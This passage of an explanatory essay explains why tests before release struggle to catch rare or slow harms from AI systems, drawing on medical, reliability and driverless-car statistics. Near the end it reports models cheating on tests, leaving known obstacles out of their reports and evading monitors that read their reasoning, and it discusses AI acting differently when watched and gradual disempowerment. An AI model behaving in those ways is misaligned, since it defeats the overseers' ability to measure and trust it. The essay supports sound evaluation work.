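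Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. AI had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to learn much about them individually.

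*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A single study is weak evidence about doctors in general, and weaker still about everyone who uses AI at work. If the effect is real, it is delayed, but the delay is short enough to test. A trial would need roughly 800 examinations in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. Four clinics performed nearly that many in three months. The trial would also need similar clinics that go without AI throughout, to show what would have happened anyway.

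### A month with a chatbot

Short tests of chatbots as companions have looked encouraging. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily chat than before it. They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so without that group the researchers could have attributed to the chatbot a decline that was happening anyway.

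*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, people were slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

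Comparisons between the groups are more reliable. For the same amount of daily use, people who talked to either voice ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. These advantages were smaller among heavier users. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The differences were small, a few hundredths of a point for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

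People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This result sounds the most alarming, but it has the weakest design behind it because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. They averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week would probably become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The trial can't distinguish that person from someone whom the chatbot made lonely.

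*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses part of this problem. Researchers assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, they checked who was still using the chatbot or playing the games. Comparing the two groups can show whether a chatbot has an effect that another daily pastime doesn't.

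Any such harm would be delayed and cumulative. A developer could run a month-long trial before release, with a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot, but it would catch only a large effect that appears quickly. The results would have limited relevance even a month later, because developers keep changing their models. Fang's team published its results on GPT-4o in March 2025, and the update that made the model more flattering came a month later.

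### Agents that do worse in groups

Developers usually test one copy of a model with one user. But companies now use models as *agents*, which carry out tasks with tools such as file editors and web browsers. They often have several agents work together, and a model that behaves well alone can behave quite differently with other agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Anthropic's models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The work was done either by a single agent or by a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each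 to meet the first goal. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brings the average to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and missing a case meant the patient died.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, about 35 points for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different task.

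Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the psychologists' term for bystanders each leaving it to someone else to help. Using another model to read the agents' transcripts, they found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where it held consistently for only one model.

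Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought teams close to the single agent's results in most cases. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents might respond differently.

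Agents that work for different people have a further problem, because they don't share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with groups in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

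In another setting, agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the groups did. The request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often ordered before reading it. The researchers repeated the failed runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of those runs succeeded, compared with about 46% when they were repeated without the rule.

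Such comparisons unfairly favor the coordinator, which sees everyone's requests from the start, and in real life there may be no coordinator. But the remedies show that some of the loss was avoidable. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, giving every agent better instructions raised the groups' success with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

Agents can also fail as a group because they reason in similar ways. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning avoided the emptier road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had average travel times under 60 minutes, and no agent did. Two other model families also shifted towards avoiding the road, though less completely. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a related experiment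 in which groups of nine agents chose between services. Groups wasted more capacity when the instructions gave all nine agents the same number than when each agent got a different one. Agents overall chose each service about equally often in both cases, so testing one agent at a time could not have told the groups apart.

These failures depend on circumstances, and the experiments show that testers can stage at least some of those circumstances. Doing so takes a lot of computation. One pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with groups of Opus 5 agents, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A company that sells a team of agents could reasonably test that team, but it is much less likely to be able to test every mixture of its own agents, its rivals' agents and people that might meet on the same road or in the same market.

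### Losing influence one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends to society the idea that a system can cause harm even when each of its parts behaves well. It argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI system rebelling or even malfunctioning.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Companies need workers, and workers' wages make them customers worth pleasing. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and avoid angering them. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders.

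If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work, a company that insists on human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human analysts will fall behind its rivals. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. But as replacements add up, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so. Kulveit and colleagues think this shift could become irreversible and, at worst, end in human extinction. They stress that it could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly, so tests of individual systems would not reveal it.

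One reply is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, while AI might eventually do the rest as well. Another reply is that people would notice and stop it. They might, but the economy could be booming in the meantime, and the obvious remedies can create new dependence. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens don't starve, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

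*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far, but it is still a forecast. Institutions may also keep serving people after they stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil money and answer less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive at least a partial loss of the need for citizens that helped build them.

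The parts of the argument about the past have the best support. States that don't rely on taxes tend to be less accountable, and companies have used their wealth to influence politics and culture, as tobacco firms did for decades. The experiments with teams of agents show on a small scale that a group can do harm when each member sticks to its own task. But each of those failures occurred within a single project, and changing the agents' instructions often fixed the problem. Nobody has observed a society losing control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their conclusion depends on three conjectures: that AI will replace most human work, that institutions will then neglect people's interests, and that people will be unable to reverse this.

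If AI systems gradually took over a country's important decisions, the harm would be delayed and cumulative, and no feasible test before release would catch it. For example, if 500 AI designs each moved 0.1% of those decisions from people to machines, every design could pass a careful test of its effect on society, yet together they would have moved half the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the total instead, for example by measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

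## How much can a test without failures prove?

Some harms are rare but easy to recognise, such as an imagined chatbot recommending a lethal dose once in ten million conversations. Statistics helps more with these harms than with slow ones, because testers can count trials and work out which failure rates are implausible given that number. The best possible result is *failure-free testing*, a run of trials or hours in which the failure never occurs, but it proves less than most people expect.

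### The rule of three

Suppose a design fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has just seen n passes can ask how large p would have to be to make that clean run surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so she solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

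When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. Rounding up to 3 gives the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The charity's office agent got through 10,000 tests without leaking a donor's details, so the upper bound on its leak rate is 3 in 10,000. If it handles 1,000 messages a day, these tests can't rule out a leak every three or four days.

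The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run this long without failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which the tester can't calculate without a prior.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one person using the service for one week counts as a trial, a failure rate of one per million trials would mean 1,200 failures every week. To show with 95% confidence that there will be fewer than one a week, testers would need about 3.6 billion trials without a failure, which is as much use as the whole service gets in three weeks.

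A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim. If the developers change the design to remove the fault, then strictly speaking the trial count starts again, because the design is new.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices any failure. Testers who ask 100 questions 100 times each have run 10,000 trials but learned very little about the questions they didn't ask.

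### A million years of test flights

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With ten copies, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. One failure is also too little evidence to estimate the rate well. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to run about three times as long to show that the system meets the limit, or 3.4 million years with one copy.

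The requirement is more reasonable than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

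Engineers can sometimes shorten testing by running it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would drop from over a million years to 16 months. But a flight computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so tests of that length would save no time. Systems that receive inputs less often also tend to do more work on each one, which makes each test longer, and somebody has to check whether each answer was right.

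Chatbots suit accelerated testing better than flight computers do, because a person might send a chatbot only a few messages a day, while a company can run thousands of copies at once. If a simulated conversation cost one cent, 3.6 billion of them would cost $36 million, which a large AI company could afford. Checking them for failures is harder. An automatic judge that missed half of all failures would double the number of conversations needed. If it also raised a false alarm once in a million conversations, people would have to read 3,600 transcripts for every 3.6 billion conversations. Running many copies at once saves time only in finding failures that appear within a conversation.

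### Fixing failures as they appear

Developers don't usually stop at the first failure. They fix the fault and carry on, so a program should become more reliable as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system, with time in units of running time:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
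| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini have consistently seen the same pattern in other programs. It occurs because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so developers remove those first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

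Butler and Finelli extended such trends for six experimental programs to see when each would become reliable enough to fly. Even if each trend continued perfectly, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. This is a particular problem for AI designs because further training can change how a model answers almost anything, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of ordinary software can often see which other parts depend on it. The long record of earlier versions of GPT-4o gave OpenAI little protection against the flattering version, because that version was a different design.

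### What the tester believed beforehand

A test record without failures can support a claim about the future only when combined with a prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much each contributes. If failures occur at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt).

Imagine an engineer who starts from ignorance, in the sense that she gives every possible value of λ the same weight. She then sees t₀ hours without a failure. High values of λ make that result unlikely, so she now weights each value in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) over those weights gives the chance that the program will survive a further t hours:

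t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, a tester would first have to observe a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is ignorant in quite this way. Giving every value equal weight puts almost all the weight on terrible programs, and an engineer who knows how a program was made can usually make a better estimate. They therefore ask what she would need to believe before the test in order to be satisfied after it. Suppose the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and she can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, she must already put that chance at 46% before the test to reach 50% after it. In another, she must start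 at 49.9%.

A 1,000-hour test without failures is weak evidence that a program fails once in a million hours rather than once in 100,000, because either program would nearly always pass. The worse program passes 99.0% of the time and the better one 99.9%. An engineer who thought the two equally likely before the test would be only 50.2% confident after a pass that the program was the better one.

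So very high confidence has to come mostly from the prior, which needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider several sources of that evidence and find each too weak. One is the track record of the method used to build the program. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the engineer started with no knowledge of how well it works, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the program misses its target. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

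Separate teams can also write the same program and let the versions vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail once in 10,000 inputs would fail together once in 100 million. In experiments they failed together much more often, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the other. Mathematical proofs help with some small, well-understood problems, but a proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the actual program or the conditions it runs in.

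Combining all this evidence helps somewhat, but Littlewood and Strigini think it falls far short of the strictest requirements. They prefer to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Under draft guidance for British nuclear plants at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection than that had to get it from another source.

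AI evaluators already depend on priors, whether or not they write them down. In assessing Mythos 5.1, for instance, METR relied more on what it knew of earlier models than on its own tests. Given the arithmetic, that seems sensible, but the assessment is only as reliable as the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that matter.

### Eight billion mice

The rule of three applies to failures that testers would never see without the product. Loneliness, depression and breast cancer also happen without it, so testers have to find out whether the product adds to them. If it adds only a little, the test must be very large to detect the difference.

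In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg gives an example from radiation safety. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate in mice. If the damage is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standards bodies accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reports that checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice for 95% confidence and 195 million for 60% confidence.

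The numbers are so large because chance makes counts vary by roughly their square root. If researchers expect 10,000 mutations, chance typically moves the count by about 100, enough to hide the 50 extra mutations caused by the radiation. If they expect a million, chance moves the count by about 1,000, so the 5,000 extra mutations stand out. Halving an effect therefore means the experiment must be four times as large. *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection* (Mossman, 2012) applies the same rule to people. Detecting any cancers caused by a dose of 1 millisievert, about a year of natural background radiation, would require studying around a billion people. At ten times the dose, it would require 10 million.

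Weinberg called such questions *trans-scientific*, meaning that they are questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but science cannot answer. He added that no finite experiment can prove something completely harmless. A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The distinction is useful for AI. Running three billion chatbot conversations is a matter of money, and computing keeps getting cheaper. Volunteers who will use a chatbot for ten years, and a matching group who will not, are much harder to recruit.

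Suppose that 5% of people become depressed in a given year, and that a chatbot raises this to 5.025%, the same 0.5% relative increase as in Weinberg's mice. To have a four in five chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 12 million people with the chatbot and 12 million without it, far more than any realistic trial could include. Yet among 1.2 billion users, the chatbot would cause 300,000 extra cases of depression a year.

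Researchers can make a small effect easier to detect by raising the dose. Weinberg notes that with 30 times the radiation, about 10 million mice would be enough. But researchers must then estimate the effect of the ordinary dose, which is difficult without knowing how damage varies with dose. Some indirect evidence suggested that damage grows with the square of the dose, in which case 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025%, 200 times less than if damage were proportional to dose. Researchers who studied people chatting with an AI for eight hours a day would have the same difficulty estimating the effect of ten minutes a day.

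### Driverless cars

In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known use of these statistics. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million), showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes RAND's calculation that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

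No developer was close to that. Fortune (2016) quoted Susan Paddock, a statistician who worked on the report, as saying that the most any of them had logged was about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. After 10 million miles without a death, the 95% bound would still be about 27 times the human rate. Testing can establish a bound on injuries sooner because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires 3.9 million injury-free miles.

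Such a test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average about three fatal accidents in 275 million miles, and would have none in only one test out of twenty. A car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

RAND's calculation ignores anything people know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) includes that knowledge by using *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the car meets its design goal", and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

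Suppose a company aims to build a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, and wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as one. If no one dies in testing, the most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining probability on a car only just worse than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to get through testing without a death. A company that starts 90% sure its car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the road test has to roughly double the odds. Zhao and colleagues find that this takes 69 million miles without a death. A company that starts only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

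RAND's 275 million miles can therefore be too many or too few, depending on what people have good reason to believe beforehand. A company that started 95% sure would not have to drive at all, which is a reason to examine the prior as closely as the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could be based on a simple safety system, separate from the learned parts of the car, that stops the car when something goes wrong, since engineers can check such a system by conventional methods. They also warn that companies keep updating their cars during road testing, so the miles may not all come from the same design.

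A commercial service can collect miles much faster than a test fleet. Waymo opened its first commercial taxi service in December 2018. At the average speed RAND used, 3,000 taxis working eight hours a day would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. Use at that scale provides evidence that testing before release could not, but passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while it accumulates. Whether early miles can justify later ones depends on how carefully the service grows. Companies can learn from this use because crashes are obvious and immediate, and their rate can be compared with that of human drivers. A chatbot company with a billion users has far more use to learn from than any taxi firm, but it has no equivalent of a crash report when a user slowly stops seeing friends.

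### Replaying real conversations

AI researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial than a pass or a fail. It helps to start with trials that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release.

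The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average, which is good for events that may happen only a few times in 100,000 conversations. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and they have since fixed some of those differences.

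A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall and gave the better forecast for 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed, which is what a developer most needs to know about. It gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to spot. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labelled at least 98.9% of the material from standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

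The rule of three still applies to simulation, because simulation also counts failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to get past this limit by measuring how close each trial came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the bad reply the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A single harmless reply reveals almost nothing about this probability, but researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies, or calculate the model's probability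 of producing one particular bad reply.

They then look at the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a bad reply once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Ten times as many prompts has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will produce a bad reply once in 100 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no bad replies.

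These figures are invented, but Jones and colleagues found that real models tend to follow this kind of pattern, with the logarithm of the highest elicitation probabilities changing as a power of the number of prompts. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, gives a reason to expect this pattern. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which among the riskiest prompts should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

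They tested this on several Claude models, mostly with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

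A factor of ten is a wide margin, but counting failures would do far worse. After 900 prompts without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 300 on the failure rate, but it does not show which prompts are dangerous or how dangerous they are.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts people will use later. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this is false, and they point out that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. The method also assumes that the straight line continues. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but nobody can check that before release, because that would require running them all.

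Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one exact sentence. A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words, so the chance that matters to a developer is higher. To estimate it, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often. They collect those replies and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it than the copy. If half the copy's replies are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write them, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. This method, called *importance sampling*, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

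Angell and colleagues also show that testing one reply per request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When it gave its single most likely reply to each, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Rephrasing a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could also change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. So a low rate of harmful replies to one wording is weak evidence of a low rate when someone else words the request differently.

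Their method needs access to the model's internal workings, which most outside evaluators don't have. They tested it on small models and single replies, and used another model to classify replies as harmful or not, so the estimates leave out any failures that model could not detect.

Two other methods from 2026 look for the prompts on which a model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a program that learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, asks more of those, and corrects the estimated error rate for the oversampling. The program estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which an ordinary score would hide.

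*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those a very long reply, and one in ten of those an absurdly long one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an absurdly long reply. At each step the program searches near the worst prompts it has found, so it doesn't have to find a one-in-1,000 event by chance. It needed as few as 200 replies, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internal workings.

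But the program builds its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words unlike what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use. They also tested only overlong and repetitive replies, which a computer can score by counting words. Nobody has a comparable score for how close a reply came to making its reader slightly more dependent on the chatbot.

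## Why can larger and longer tests still miss long-term effects?

The calculations for failure-free testing all assume that the trials resemble later use. Suppose 1% of what people will do with a chatbot is of a kind the testers never try. After a million tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate in the other 99% below 3 in a million. But the tests provide no information about the untested 1%, where the chatbot might fail every time, so the overall failure rate could still be about 1 in 100, even after a billion more tests of the same kind.

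### Harms that take their own time

Medical researchers often measure a study in *person-years*, the number of people multiplied by the years each takes part. Following 120,000 people for a month gives 10,000 person-years, and so does following 1,000 people for ten years. If a harm occurs at a constant rate, the two studies are equally good at finding it. If the harm takes five years of use to develop, the one-month study can't find it, no matter how many people take part.

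Engineers face the same wait with computer chips that should last a decade, and they shorten it with heat. A formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius gives the speed-up:

e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the chip's normal temperature and T₂ is the test temperature, both in kelvin. The constant k is 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin, and E, the *activation energy*, describes how strongly heat speeds up the reaction that wears out the chip. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in an oven simulate nearly nine years of use. If E is 0.3, it ages only about 6.5 times as fast, and the same 1,000 hours simulate about nine months. An engineer therefore can't interpret the test without knowing which reaction will destroy the chip.

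Nobody knows what would speed up loneliness or the loss of writing skills the way heat speeds up aging in materials. The obvious candidate is more hours of use a day, but that can't reproduce how a user's life changes over several years. Someone who talks to a chatbot for eight hours a day gets through as many hours in six weeks as a ten-minute-a-day user does in five and a half years. But those years might take a girl from 13 to 18, and a six-week test at 13 can't show how the chatbot would affect which friends she makes at 16.

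### People change around the system

Anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, did well on test tracks. In the early 1980s researchers followed a Munich taxi fleet in which only some of the cars had them, and those cars had about as many accidents as the others. Observers who rode along as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply. The track tests had measured the brakes correctly, but the drivers offset the extra safety by taking more risks.

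Something similar could happen when people check an AI system's work. Suppose an AI makes 5 mistakes in every 100 documents, and in a two-month test a human reviewer catches 4 of them and 1 gets through. After a year of finding very little wrong, the reviewer starts to skim and catches only 1 or 2 of the 5, so 3 or 4 get through, even though the AI hasn't changed. The fall in adenoma detection at the Polish clinics may be a real case of this, though a change in the patients could also explain it.

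Institutions adapt more slowly than people, and their changes are harder to reverse. A law firm that trusts its AI might stop hiring the junior lawyers who used to learn the trade by checking documents, and ten years later have few senior lawyers who know the trade. A test before release can't show this, because the firm still has its junior lawyers then. A trial with 1,000 pupils also can't show how examiners will rewrite their exams once every pupil in the country has an AI tutor.

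Adaptation can also reduce harm. People learn what a chatbot is bad at, and the novelty that kept them up late in the first month may wear off by the sixth. An evaluator may not know whether adaptation will increase or reduce harm, so she can't account for it by adding a fixed safety margin to her results.

### The system changes too

In early November 2026, peralice published a post about how models often keep cheating even on obvious tests. peralice expected this finding to go out of date eventually, but not as soon as it did. Four days after the post, Fable 5.2 came out, and it cheated far less when a line in its instructions identified the task as a benchmark.

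Much of a test record usually carries over from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for two models released in November. Both performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An evaluator who relied on the older model's record would have missed these changes.

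Over ten years, small changes of this kind add up. If a company updates its chatbot every two months, someone who keeps using it will go through 60 versions. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one update introduces such a fault is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. At 5% per update, it is about 95%. Updates also remove faults, so the user won't necessarily end up with a bad chatbot, but even a thorough test of the first version is weak evidence about the whole ten years.

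Frequent new versions also make slow effects hard to study. If a company replaces each version after two months, nobody can study ten years' use of any one of them. Researchers can follow people who use the whole series, but their result will describe a mixture of 60 designs, most of them out of use by the time the study ends.

### Situations nobody can stage safely

In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guesses in his essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that road tests helped regulators catch the company. He points out that nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system, which would mean giving it a real opportunity to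 disempower people and seeing whether it does so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same point with a story in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so you've learned little about what he would do with a real army.

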